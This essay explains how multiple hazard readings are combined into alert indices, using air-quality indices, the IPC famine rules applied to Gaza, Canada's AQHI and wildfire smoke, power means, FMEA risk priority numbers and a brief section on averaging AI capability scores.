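For the AQI, n is larger than the number of pollutants, because the agency also takes the highest reading among its monitors. A city with five fine-particle monitors and three ozone monitors has eight chances for a false reading.

Taking the highest of several noisy readings also pushes the published number up. Suppose the true sub-index is 95 at every monitor, and each reading has a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of four readings then averages about 100, and the highest of eight about 102. The area would often be rated orange even though the true sub-index was below the orange range at every monitor.

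The combined false alarm rate is lower when the dimensions' errors are positively correlated. If the errors always coincide, four dimensions give false alarms 5% of the time, the same rate as a single dimension. In an intermediate case, suppose that on half of all days a shared fault, such as a bad calibration, makes all four dimensions right or wrong together, and on the other half their errors are independent. The false alarm rate is then the average of 5% and 18.5%, or 11.8%. With eight dimensions it is 19.3%. If the errors tend to fall on different days, the rate is slightly higher than under independence, but it cannot exceed the sum of the separate rates, which is 20% for four dimensions and 40% for eight.

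The combined false-alarm rate depends on whether the errors are correlated, not on whether the hazards are. Ozone and fine particles may both rise in hot, still weather, but if the instruments measuring them fail independently, that link does not reduce false alarms on clean days. Forecast errors can be correlated, because one mistaken wind forecast can distort the predictions for every pollutant. A designer can measure the actual false-alarm rate by counting how often at least one dimension was over its limit on past days that turned out to be safe.

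Raising the limit for each dimension reduces false alarms. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% with independent errors, each dimension's rate must be 1.27% if there are four dimensions, or 0.64% if there are eight. The higher limits also miss more real hazards. If the errors are normally distributed and a hazard raises its own dimension by three standard deviations, that dimension detects the hazard 91% of the time at a 5% false alarm rate, 78% with the limit for four dimensions, and 70% with the limit for eight.

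Another remedy is to repeat any reading that is over the limit and sound the alarm only if the second is also over it. If the errors are independent, this cuts the false alarm rate for each dimension from 5% to 0.25%, and the rate for four dimensions to about 1%. But if each reading has a 10% chance of missing a real hazard, requiring two positive readings raises that chance to 19%. Repeating a reading also takes time, so this remedy may suit an air quality agency better than a tornado forecaster.

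### Requiring several dimensions at once

Another way to cut false alarms is to require more than one dimension to exceed its limit. An all-of rule requires every dimension to exceed its limit, and a some-of rule requires a set number, such as two out of four. If the dimensions share a scale and a limit, these rules, like the maximum, select one sub-index by rank. A two-of-four rule is equivalent to publishing the second-highest sub-index, because at least two dimensions are over the limit exactly when the second-highest is. An all-of rule is equivalent to publishing the lowest.

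The table shows how the number of required signs affects both kinds of error. The figures hold if a true case has all four signs, each sign has a 5% chance of appearing falsely in a safe case and a 10% chance of going unnoticed in a true one, and the errors are independent.

| Signs required | False alarms | True cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 18.5% | 0.01% |
| Two | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Three | 0.05% | 5.2% |
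| All four | 0.0006% | 34.4% |

The all-of rule almost never gives a false alarm, but it misses about a third of true cases because one unnoticed sign blocks the alarm. Requiring two signs seems to be a better trade-off.

This trade-off depends on the last assumption, that a true case has all four signs. That is reasonable when the dimensions are symptoms of a single condition, but with parallel hazards a true case may involve only one of them. A two-of-four rule would then need a false reading on another dimension to set off the alarm, and it would miss 87% of true cases, compared with about 9% for the maximum. A some-of rule is therefore a poor choice for air pollutants, where ozone alone can send people to hospital, and a much better one for a disease or a famine.

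Correlation has the opposite effect on an all-of rule. The rule misses 10% of true cases instead of 34% if the four signs always go unnoticed together, but its false alarms rise from almost nothing to 5% if false signs always appear together.

### The famine thresholds in Gaza

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is the scale that UN agencies, governments and aid groups use to grade hunger crises, from Phase 1 to Phase 5. It uses an all-of rule for famine, the highest phase for an area, with three thresholds:

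- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, judged by weight for height, or at least 15%, judged by the circumference of the upper arm.
- At least two people in every 10,000, or four in every 10,000 children under five, die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease, as The Independent describes the limit.

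The death threshold is very high, at 100 deaths a day in a population of 500,000, so famine classifications are rare. The one for Gaza on 22 August 2025 was only the fifth since the IPC began in 2004, according to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza’s Descent into Famine*.

Strict proof that all three thresholds have been reached is often impossible in a war, so the IPC has a second standard, called famine with reasonable evidence. FEWS NET (2025), a famine early-warning network, explains that this requires direct evidence that two thresholds have been reached, and a reasonable judgement from the wider evidence that the third probably has been too. It is stricter than a two-of-three rule because analysts can't declare famine if they think the third threshold has not been reached.

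If each piece of direct evidence has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, a rule that requires all three would miss 27% of famines, while a rule that requires any two would miss 2.8%. The reasonable-evidence standard would fall between them, depending on how readily analysts infer the missing piece.

The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025), a group of independent experts, applied this standard to Gaza for 1 July to 15 August 2025. It based its hunger findings on a telephone survey in July and its malnutrition findings on arm measurements of children at clinics, feeding programmes and similar sites.

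| Governorate | Households reporting very severe hunger | Malnourished children, by arm measurement | Committee's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Gaza | 28% | Not enough evidence | No classification |
| Gaza | 36% | Above 15% | Famine with reasonable evidence |
| Deir al-Balah | 33% | 9% | Phase 4 (Emergency) |
| Khan Younis | 22% | Below 15% | Phase 4 (Emergency) |

Under a worst-dimension rule, the Committee would have declared famine in all four governorates based on hunger alone, but it declared famine only in Gaza Governorate, which contains Gaza City.

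Even there, the evidence on deaths was indirect. No survey adequately covered the previous six weeks, when malnutrition was rising fastest. An earlier household study had found about one death per 10,000 people per day between October 2023 and January 2025, including deaths from violence. That was roughly double the official rate but below the famine threshold. By 15 August, Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to starvation or malnutrition. That is far too few to meet the threshold, so the conclusion depends on the Committee's view that official records omit many of the deaths not caused by injury. The IPC judged it reasonable to infer that the threshold had probably been reached, as PBS reported in *Experts warned that Gaza was at risk of famine*.

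Israel rejected the classification. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT (2025), the defence body that handles civilian affairs in the territories, accused the IPC of misusing the 15% threshold for arm measurements. The famine scholar Alex de Waal replied that the thresholds had not changed and that arm measurements are standard practice when better data are missing (Thomas, BBC, *Israel's claim IPC changed methodology is false, famine expert says*).

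The main difficulty is that the two malnutrition measures may not share a scale. The Committee acknowledges that a result above 15% by arm measurement can't by itself separate Phase 4 from Phase 5. To justify the 15% limit, it used a study of surveys from the Middle East, in which weight for height gave a median rate 1.9 times as high as arm measurement. At that ratio, 15% by arm measurement corresponds to 28.5% by weight for height, close to the usual 30%. The conversion is sensible, but it rests on a regional median, and nobody had the data to check it in Gaza. The sample may also understate malnutrition, because many of the children measured were already receiving nutritional products and probably looked healthier than the population. In a statement that December, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) repeated that screening data probably understate malnutrition in Gaza.

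North Gaza shows the main weakness of an all-of rule. The Committee thought conditions there were similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse, but had too little evidence to classify the area. One missing measurement can block an alert under an all-of rule, whereas a maximum misses only the danger on the unmeasured dimension and can still trigger an alert from any other. Whoever controls access to an area can therefore prevent a classification even if conditions have not improved, which is a strong argument for letting analysts infer a missing measurement.

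An all-of rule also necessarily triggers late when the signs appear in sequence. People usually run short of food first, then lose weight, then die, so an area reaches the last threshold only after deaths have begun. In mid-August, Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis were still in Phase 4, but the Committee projected that both would cross the famine thresholds by the end of September. By December, after a ceasefire in October, the IPC no longer classified any part of Gaza as in famine.

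A service that requires several signs for its top alert level also needs an earlier warning that fewer signs can trigger. The IPC, for example, issued an alert for Gaza on 29 July, more than three weeks before it declared famine.

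## Adding weighted dimensions into a composite score

A weighted composite, S = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, counts the hazards that the maximum ignores, so any reading can move the score.

### What a weight means

Weights set the rates of exchange between dimensions rather than measuring each dimension's importance. For example, a storm index might be S = 2d + v, where d is the flood depth in centimetres and v is the wind speed in kilometres per hour. One extra centimetre of water adds as much to the score as two extra kilometres per hour of wind, so the index treats them as equally bad. In general, one unit of dimension i adds as much to the score as wᵢ/wⱼ units of dimension j.

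If a composite score gives flood depth in centimetres a weight of 2 and gust speed in kilometres per hour a weight of 1, switching depth to metres means raising its weight to 200 to keep the ranking the same, although flooding is no more important than before. A dimension with a large weight can also have little influence on the alert level. In a town where floods never exceed 5 centimetres and gusts reach 100 kilometres per hour, depth adds at most 10 points and wind adds up to 100, so wind determines nearly every alert even though depth has twice the weight.

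When a service asks experts to set the weights, an expert who calls flooding "twice as important" as wind hasn't said how much of each they are comparing. A better question is how much extra wind would do the same harm as ten more centimetres of water. The answer gives the ratio of the weights, and the service can check it against damage records.

### When the harms add up

Adding the dimensions makes sense only when they cause the same kind of harm, measured in the same unit (such as extra deaths per day), and a given rise in one does the same damage whatever the level of the others.

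Addition seems to suit air pollution reasonably well. *A Multi-Pollutant Air Quality Health Index (AQHI) Based on Short-Term Respiratory Effects* notes that experiments on people have found some pollutants that strengthen each other's effects and some that weaken them, but mostly at concentrations well above normal. Without better evidence at everyday levels, it treats addition as the default.

Pollen may be an exception. The same article cites a study of Brussels in which birch pollen had a stronger effect on asthma admissions when ozone was in roughly the top 15% of its range. A weighted sum can't represent that, because it adds the same amount for a given rise in pollen whatever the ozone level. A designer could add a term that multiplies pollen by ozone, but would need enough data to estimate its weight.

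### Canada's Air Quality Health Index

Canada uses an additive index, the Air Quality Health Index (AQHI). It began to replace an older single-pollutant index on 24 June 2007, and every province except Québec now uses it, according to the Government of Canada's *About the Air Quality Health Index (AQHI)*.

One complaint about the old index was that it reassured people too easily. *Improving the Canadian Air Quality Index (AQI) Formulation* (Economou, 2007) cites a report by Toronto's public health department that more than 92% of premature deaths and hospital admissions due to air pollution occurred when the index read "good" or "very good". Air rated "good" could therefore still do harm, but the figure is weaker evidence against the index than it seems. If even low pollution does some harm and most days are fairly clean, most of the harm will fall on clean days under any index.

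Taylor (2018), in *The Air Quality Health Index (AQHI) and the AQHI-Plus*, gives the formula for the replacement:

AQHI = (10 / 10.4) × 100 × [(e^(0.000871 × NO₂) − 1) + (e^(0.000537 × O₃) − 1) + (e^(0.000487 × PM2.5) − 1)]

Nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) and ozone (O₃) are measured in parts per billion, and fine particles (PM2.5) in micrograms per cubic metre. Each reading is an average over the past three hours.

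The three coefficients come from research that compared daily deaths with daily pollution in large Canadian cities. Taylor counts ten cities, while Chen and Copes (2013), in *Review of Air Quality Index and Air Quality Health Index*, count twelve. For each pollutant, e^(coefficient × concentration) is the expected number of deaths divided by the number expected with none of that pollutant, and subtracting 1 gives the excess. Expected deaths rise by 0.87% for ten more parts per billion of nitrogen dioxide, 0.54% for ten more parts per billion of ozone, and 0.49% for ten more micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. The formula adds the three excesses and rescales the total so that 10.4% scores 10, which makes each point equivalent to about 1% more deaths.

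With risks this small, the exponentials hardly matter, and the index is very nearly a plain weighted sum:

AQHI ≈ 0.084 × NO₂ + 0.052 × O₃ + 0.047 × PM2.5

One part per billion of nitrogen dioxide adds about as much to the score as 1.6 parts per billion of ozone or 1.8 micrograms per cubic metre of fine particles. Nitrogen dioxide has the largest weight only because of its unit. One part per billion is about 1.9 micrograms per cubic metre, so measuring nitrogen dioxide in micrograms per cubic metre would make its weight the smallest.

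The published scale has four categories: Low (1 to 3), Moderate (4 to 6), High (7 to 10) and Very High (above 10). At Moderate, the general population can carry on as usual unless they have symptoms such as coughing. At High, people with such symptoms should consider cutting back on strenuous outdoor activity, and people at higher risk should cut back even without symptoms.

### How far to trust the weights

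The coefficients come from models that examine one pollutant at a time, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved global air quality health index reveals ozone and nitrogen dioxide*. If traffic makes nitrogen dioxide and fine particles rise together, each coefficient captures part of the other pollutant's effect, and the sum includes that part twice.

The double counting can be large. Wang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the health risk using multi-pollutant air quality health index*, built two indices for Tianjin, China, from the same deaths between 2018 and 2020. The first used a separate model for each pollutant, and the second used a single model for all of them. In the joint model, the coefficient for fine particles fell to less than a quarter of its separate value, while the ozone coefficient barely changed. One microgram of ozone therefore counted as much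 as 2.2 micrograms of fine particles in the first index and 9.4 in the second.

Yet the two indices tracked deaths about equally well. When each rose from its 25th to its 75th percentile, deaths rose by 2.06% with the first and 1.69% with the second. When pollutants rise and fall together, shifting weight from one to another has little effect on the total. Weights that are good enough for a daily warning can therefore mislead an official who uses them to decide which pollutant to cut. Chen and Copes describe nitrogen dioxide as a marker for traffic pollution, so its weight in the Canadian formula may partly reflect other substances in exhaust. Removing only nitrogen dioxide might then lower the index by more than the health risk actually fell.

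### What went wrong in wildfire smoke

Weights that suit an ordinary mixture of pollutants can fail when the mixture changes. The table applies the Canadian formula to invented readings for three hours. The "smoke value" is a separate score that British Columbia calculates from fine particles alone.

| Hour | NO₂, ozone, PM2.5 | Points from each | Formula | Smoke value | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
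| Ordinary city air | 20, 30, 10 | 1.69 + 1.56 + 0.47 | 3.72 | 1 | 4, Moderate |
| Wildfire smoke | 5, 20, 100 | 0.42 + 1.04 + 4.80 | 6.26 | 10 | 10, High |
| High ozone | 5, 100, 10 | 0.42 + 5.30 + 0.47 | 6.19 | 1 | 6, Moderate |

On the formula alone, the smoky hour scores 6, so most people would hear that they could carry on as usual. A whole day at 100 micrograms would score 182 on the American AQI, well into the Unhealthy range. If fine particles were the only pollutant, they would have to reach 144 micrograms for the formula to give a 7 and 203 micrograms for a 10. This eclipsing occurs because the scale suits city air, where three pollutants usually raise the score together, while smoke raises mainly one.

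Taylor, a meteorologist at the province's environment ministry, says people in small communities complained that the index did not reflect the risk from smoke. The weight on fine particles was based on large cities, most of them in central and eastern Canada. The three-hour average was also a problem, because smoke raises fine particle levels much faster than city pollution does.

The province introduced a correction in 2016 and replaced it in 2018, after a summer of widespread smoke. The British Columbia Centre for Disease Control (BCCDC) designed the replacement, the Wildfire Season AQHI-Plus. It divides the latest one-hour reading of fine particles by ten and rounds up, so 100 micrograms gives 10 and 101 gives 11, which is Very High. The province publishes the result of the regular AQHI formula or the AQHI-Plus, whichever is greater. BCCDC's *Wildfire Smoke and the Air Quality Health Index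 (AQHI)* (2023) describes the same hourly comparison. Ontario and Alberta later joined most other provinces in using a smoke-adjusted index, according to CTV News' *This wildfire season, changes are coming to better inform people*.

In British Columbia's fire seasons from 2010 to 2017, the old formula tracked total deaths better than the value based on fine particles alone, which tracked asthma better. The BCCDC based the change on respiratory effects. That is a reasonable priority for a smoke warning, because people with asthma can act on the warning within the hour, but a service concerned only with deaths might have kept the old formula.

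The result is a worst-dimension rule applied to a composite and one of its own ingredients. It still preserves order, since neither score falls when a pollutant rises, but it protects against eclipsing only for fine particles. In the high-ozone hour, the published value stays at Moderate, even though eight hours at that level would score 187 on the American AQI, which is Unhealthy. A score of 10 can also now mean either 10.4% more deaths, if it comes from the formula, or a particle reading above 90 and up to 100 micrograms, if it comes from the smoke rule.

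### Do additive indices predict illness better?

In California, how well the AQI tracked respiratory illness depended on the season. *Evaluating the U.S. Air Quality Index as a risk communication tool* (Cromar, Ghazipura and colleagues, 2020) compared the index with 1.37 million emergency visits for respiratory illness in 25 counties between 2012 and 2014. From November to February, when the AQI rose from its 25th to its 75th percentile, visits rose by 4% in the San Joaquin Valley and the San Francisco Bay Area and by 2% in Southern California. Fine particles dominated the winter air, so an index based on a single pollutant missed very little.

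From March to October, the AQI still tracked visits in the Bay Area but not in the other two regions. The combination rule probably wasn't the reason in the San Joaquin Valley, because none of the three pollutants the study measured tracked visits there either. In Southern California, the individual pollutants did track visits.

Cromar and colleagues then built an additive index from published risk estimates and tested it in four counties around Los Angeles. In the warm months, the same kind of rise in this index was associated with 2% more visits (95% confidence interval 1% to 3%), compared with no change for the AQI (−2% to 1%). In the cool months, the two indices performed almost equally well. The researchers tested the additive index only where the AQI had already failed, so the result can't show which would do better across the state.

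*Comparing associations of respiratory risk for the EPA Air Quality Index* (2020) found a similar result in New York with a fairer test. It set the weights using emergency visits in the Bronx and Queens from 2005 to 2010, then tested the index on separate data, the visits from 2011 to 2013. From April to September, a rise in the additive index was associated with 3% more visits (1% to 5%), while the AQI again showed no link (−1% to 2%). The additive index still had an advantage, because its weights were fitted to the same two counties.

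The largest comparison, by Huang and colleagues, covers 19.8 million deaths in 482 cities across 12 countries and territories. They used the first 70% of each city's record to set the weights and the last 30% to test them. An additive index with jointly estimated weights had the strongest link to deaths, followed by one with separately estimated weights, and then by the American, Chinese and European AQIs. Deaths rose steadily with the jointly weighted index but tended to level off or fall at high values of the other four indices.

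Wang and colleagues found a wider gap in Tianjin, where deaths rose by 0.62% with the AQI and by 2.06% with their separately estimated index. But they built and tested their indices on the same three years of data, which makes the indices look better than they would on new data.

The AQI seems to have an advantage over the AQHI in extreme episodes. Chen and Copes calculated both indices from hourly readings at 47 stations in Ontario between 2003 and 2010. In the worst episodes, the AQI responded more to brief jumps in ozone and fine particles, and the AQHI responded more to nitrogen dioxide. They didn't measure health effects in those episodes, but the AQHI's weaker response to fine particles was also a problem in British Columbia during smoke.

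None of the comparisons with the AQI isolates the effect of adding. The additive indices also take their sub-indices from health data instead of legal limits, so either the adding or the health data could explain their better predictions. A clean test would apply the sum and the maximum to the same sub-indices. The Monterrey study of heat and air pollution in the first section did this, and its sums did better than the maximum, but only by a few per cent. There is therefore a fair case for adding in daily health advice. The case is weaker for an emergency alarm, which has to work on the days when one pollutant may be far outside its usual range.

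### Between the average and the maximum

Designers don't have to choose between the two extremes. The power mean lets every dimension count but gives extra influence to the high ones:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root to return to the original scale. With p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the highest score. For profile A, (90, 10, 10), with p = 3, the cubes add up to 729,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 731,000. Their average is about 243,667, and the cube root of that is about 62.5.

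| Exponent | A = (90, 10, 10) | B = (40, 40, 40) | C = (90, 80, 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 36.7 | 40 | 83.3 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 40 | 83.6 |
| 10 | 80.6 | 40 | 84.6 |
| No limit (maximum) | 90 | 40 | 90 |

B stays at 40 because all its scores are equal. A overtakes B at an exponent of just under 1.2 and passes the danger point of 50 at about 1.8. C stays ahead of A at every finite exponent, though not under the maximum. The gap between them shrinks from 47 points at an exponent of 1 to 4 points at an exponent of 10.

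Like the plain average, a power mean can cause eclipsing but not ambiguity. If one hazard is exactly at the danger point of 50 and the other two are at 0, the composite score is only 34.7 with an exponent of 3 and 44.8 with an exponent of 10.

Low-scoring dimensions still dilute the score. If the designer adds seven more hazards, each scored 10, to profile A, the score with an exponent of 3 falls from 62.5 to 41.9, back below the danger point. When one hazard is high and the rest are near zero, the score is roughly the highest value times n^(−1/p). Keeping the score within 10% of that value requires an exponent of about 10 for three dimensions and about 22 for ten. A designer who adds dimensions should therefore also reconsider the exponent.

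The exponent in a power mean needs justification, as the weights do, because it sets how much several moderate hazards count relative to one severe hazard. Records of actual harm are the best guide to choosing it. The power mean also needs sub-indices that share a unit and a zero point, because moving the zero can change the ranking.

### A formula said to avoid both defects

Swamee and Tyagi proposed a close relative of the power mean for air pollution in 1999. Their function leaves out the division by n:

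I = (x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)^(1/p)

They presented it as free of both eclipsing and ambiguity, in roughly the narrower sense from the first section. Later users often set the exponent at about 2.5, which gives 90.3 for A, 62.1 for B and 129.6 for C.

Half of the claim holds. The function's result is never lower than the highest hazard score, so it can't hide a dangerous hazard. It also ranks A above B, which the plain sum gets wrong. But the function still produces ambiguity, because B scores 62.1, past the danger point, although none of its hazards scores above 40.

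Raising the cut-point doesn't solve the problem. The profile (50, 0, 0) scores 50 and should trigger the alarm, but (49, 49, 49) scores 76 and should not, because none of its hazards has reached the danger point. Any cut-point low enough to catch the first also catches the second. Changing the exponent doesn't help either, because n equal scores of x combine to x × n^(1/p), which is more than x for any finite p. With an exponent of 2.5, the increase is 55% for three dimensions, 90% for five and 151% for ten. When all dimensions share one limit, only an alarm based on the maximum score avoids both defects, as the first section showed.

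Data from Mosul, Iraq, give one example of how many extra alarms this can cause. *Assessment of Air Quality through Multiple Air Quality Index Models* (Shihab, 2023) applied the maximum and the 2.5 function to the same five pollutants there on 226 days in 2013 and early 2014.

| Days with an index above | Maximum | Function with exponent 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 158 |
| 150 | 13 | 71 |
| 200 | 0 | 15 |

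The function never falls below the maximum, so the 71 days it rated Unhealthy or worse include all 13 days when the maximum exceeded 150. On the other 58 days, no single pollutant had reached the Unhealthy level.

Shihab considers the function more comprehensive and more useful for managing air quality, but had no health data to show whether those 58 days were more harmful than the maximum indicated. One index also explained 97.6% of the variation in the other, so most of the extra alarms probably came from applying the AQI's cut-points to an index that averaged about a third higher. A service that changes its aggregation rule also has to set new cut-points.

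### Averaging AI ability across domains

Averages cause similar trouble in measuring artificial intelligence. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed measuring progress towards human-level general intelligence by scoring a model from 0 to 100 in ten areas, such as mathematics and long-term memory storage, and averaging the scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 58% despite scoring zero for long-term memory storage.

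Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that strengths elsewhere shouldn't make up for a missing ability. Fourati proposes a power mean with exponents below 1, which gives low scores more influence. GPT-5's score falls from 58% at an exponent of 1 to 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0 (the geometric mean) and nearly zero at −0.5. The final measure averages the scores over all exponents from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5 from 58% to 24% and the older GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

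The objection is sound, but the new numbers are sensitive to how zero scores are handled. At exponents of zero and below, a single zero would reduce the result to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Making that number a hundred times larger, though still far below 1%, would raise GPT-5's result from 16% to about 25%. Fourati also argues that 24% is close to the model's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test. This is weak support because the share of puzzles a model solves needn't be on the same scale as an average of ten abilities.

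More importantly, an alert level needs the opposite correction from a measure of general intelligence, because a model must have every ability to count as general but may need only one to be dangerous. If the scores in profile A measured three dangerous abilities, lowering the exponent from 1 to 0 and then to −1 would reduce its score from 36.7 to 20.8 and then to 14.2, while B stayed at 40. A developer who used Fourati's measure to trigger safeguards would therefore be even more likely to miss a model with one dangerous ability than one who used a plain average. A measure used to trigger safeguards needs an exponent well above 1.

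## Multiplying scores, and when a product is justified

Averages and sums are mainly useful for parallel hazards. Multiplying can be exactly right for factors of one hazard, provided the numbers are real quantities and not ranks.

### Expected loss and chains of events

Suppose a river floods a town once in 50 years on average, and each flood costs £20 million. Over 1,000 years the town can expect about 20 floods and £400 million of damage, or £400,000 a year. Multiplying the annual frequency by the loss per flood (0.02 × £20 million) gives the same figure, the expected annual loss. Both quantities have a true zero, so doubling either one doubles the expected loss. Some estimates of harm from AI systems use the same product.

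The chance that every step in a chain happens is also a product:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying two probabilities gives the chance of both events only if the second is the probability given that the first has happened. Suppose a severe storm has a 2% chance of striking in any year, and a town's flood pumps are out of order 1% of the time. If the two were unrelated, the chance of a storm arriving while the pumps are down would be 0.02% a year. But if storms often cut the power, so that the pumps fail in 30% of them, the chance is 0.6%, which is 30 times as high.

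*Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency management agency FEMA, describes a widely used formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which multiplies the probability of harm by the size of the loss. The formula has a good record for natural hazards. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces it to nineteenth-century flood forecasting on the Thames. For a flood, the threat is the annual probability of a given flow of water, the vulnerability is the chance that the defences fail under that load, and the consequence is the resulting loss. Engineers can estimate each from records or physical models and compare the results with real floods. Even so, the Council says that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10 or more is not uncommon in mature risk assessments, so an expected loss of £400,000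 a year is not clearly worse than one of £200,000.

The frequency used in the product also has to suit the decision. Cox (2009), in *Some Limitations of Frequency as a Component of Risk*, warns against assuming that the less frequent of two equally severe risks is the smaller one. Suppose one machine part always fails after exactly two years, while another fails at random, once in ten years on average. On a one-year mission with new parts, the first never fails and the second fails about 10% of the time.

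A product, like a sum, lets a low score on one dimension offset a high score on another, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. For example, a flood that is ten times as costly but ten times as rare has the same expected loss. This is correct if only the long-run average matters. A service that considers one disaster with 1,000 deaths worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each needs more than expected deaths to rank them.

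Logarithms also explain why adding ranks can sometimes work. Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, engineers rank each hazard's severity, the driver's exposure to it, and how hard it is to control, then add the three ranks. According to Krisper, totals up to 6 fall in the lowest class, and totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 lead to safety levels A to D. If one extra rank always multiplies the underlying quantity by about the same factor, adding the ranks amounts to multiplying the quantities. The scheme is weakest at the boundaries between ranks. Krisper notes that dropping from level D to level C can halve the development effort, yet the standard doesn't make clear where "a few times a year" ends and "once a month" begins.

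### Multiplying ranks from 1 to 10

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways a product or process could go wrong. They rank each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect. Traditionally, they then multiply the three ranks to get a risk priority number and deal with the highest numbers first.

The risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000, but Wheeler (2011) notes in the Quality Digest article *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that only 120 values are possible. None lies between 901 and 999 (*Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste*, 2018), and only 60 of the 1,000 combinations exceed 500. The gaps do little harm by themselves, because a ranking uses only the order, but ties are more troublesome. For example, 24 combinations of severity, occurrence and detection ranks give 120. In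 *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, Barsalou (2022) compares two of them, written in the same order: (10, 6, 2), which threatens life, and (2, 6, 10), which customers would hardly notice.

Multiplying ranks can also put hazards in the wrong order, because the quantities behind the ranks grow very unevenly from one rank to the next. In *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, Kornek and Bert (2024) print the scale used in their hospital department in Erlangen, Germany. It gives a frequency for each occurrence rank and a percentage for each detection rank, which is read here as the share of failures that go undetected. Multiplying the frequency by this share gives the number of undetected failures a year.

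| Occurrence rank | Detection rank | Product of ranks | Sum of ranks | Undetected failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (each day) | 2 (0.2%) | 16 | 10 | 0.73 |
| 4 (once a month) | 5 (2%) | 20 | 9 | 0.24 |
| 4 (once a month) | 4 (1%) | 16 | 8 | 0.12 |
| 2 (once a year) | 9 (50%) | 18 | 11 | 0.50 |

The daily failure gets through three times as often as the one in the second row, but its product is lower. Adding the ranks puts the first three rows in the right order because the scale is roughly logarithmic. The match is not exact, so the last row has the highest sum but not the highest rate.

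Multiplying the ranks can also give severity too little weight. A catastrophic fault at (10, 2, 2) scores 40, while a middling one at (4, 4, 4) scores 64 and gets attention first. On the Erlangen scale, the catastrophic fault is a fatal error that happens once a year and escapes detection 0.2% of the time, so it causes about one death in 500 years. The middling fault causes mild side effects about once in eight years, or 60 times as often. Putting it first makes sense only if a death is less than 60 times as bad as a mild side effect, and the severity ranks of 10 and 4 make a death count as 2.5 times as bad.

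*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) adds that small changes in rank affect the risk priority number (RPN) unevenly. Raising a rank from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 11%. A one-point disagreement between two raters can therefore change the product by a much larger percentage at the bottom of a scale than at the top.

### The action priority table

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a handbook that replaced the risk priority number with a lookup table. The table assigns each combination of ranks an action priority of High, Medium or Low, and gives severity the most weight and detection the least. Engineers must respond to a High rating by improving the design or process, or by recording why the existing controls are enough.

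In the version of the table that Barsalou prints, (9, 4, 2) is High with a product of 72, and (3, 7, 10) is Low with a product of 210. The two faults that tied at 120 are now High and Low. However, (10, 2, 2) and (4, 4, 4) are both Low, so the table no longer ranks the catastrophic fault below the other one but doesn't rank it above either.

The disagreement between the two methods depends on the cut-off for the product and on the mix of faults. Barsalou simulated 10,000 faults, with every rank equally common, and compared the table with a product cut-off of 100. When both High and Medium counted as requiring action, the methods disagreed on 1,384 faults, or about 14%. Of these, 759 required action only under the table and 625 only under the product. The total workload was almost the same, but real lists of faults don't contain every rank equally often, so their results may differ.

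Kornek and Bert drew their 10,000 simulated faults from a distribution based on published radiotherapy ratings, and improved occurrence or detection at random until each fault became acceptable. This took an average of 1.7 improvements per fault with the table and 3.6 with the product. The comparison depends on the product's cut-offs of 110 and 27, which they adapted from German recommendations. Needing fewer improvements is an advantage only if the extra improvements required by the product were unnecessary, and a simulation of ranks can't show that. They could also tune a weighted sum of the three ranks to behave much like the table.

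A test on real clinical work gave less stable results. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) asked nine physicists at cancer centres in Ontario to rank 63 possible failures. The traditional method flagged the top quarter by product, plus any failure with a severity of 8 or more. The new method flagged everything the table rated High or Medium. The researchers combined the nine sets of scores in three ways.

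| Scores used for each failure | Flagged by the traditional method | Flagged by the table |
|---|---|---|
| Average of every score | 24 | 8 |
| Highest of every score | 30 | 38 |
| Highest severity, lowest occurrence, average detection | 30 | 7 |

Their main comparison uses the last row, where the traditional method flagged the table's seven failures and 23 more. They conclude that differences in scoring appeared to affect the table less. But the number of failures the table flagged varied from 7 to 38, which suggests the opposite for that measure. The traditional count is steadier partly because a quarter of the list always qualifies.

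The last row also shows how much a severity-led table still depends on occurrence. The table rated 16 of the 19 failures with a severity of 8 or more as Low, including a collision with a patient. It rates every failure with an occurrence score of 1 as Low, so using the lowest of nine people's occurrence scores makes a Low rating much more likely.

Wheeler prefers to read the three ranks as the digits of one number, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection. This respects ordinal scales because it does no arithmetic on the ranks. The drawback, which the theorems on separate ordinal scales predict, is that severity decides every comparison unless two faults tie on it. One reader objected that 811 then outranks 799. A severe fault that almost never happens and is easy to catch would come before a slightly milder one that is frequent and nearly undetectable.

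### When one factor is zero

Krisper warns that if a scale includes 0, a single zero can make the whole product zero, however extreme the other ratings are. This is the right result when the scores are factors of one hazard and the zero is a true one. But people often enter zero because they have no evidence of a danger, which doesn't mean the danger is absent.

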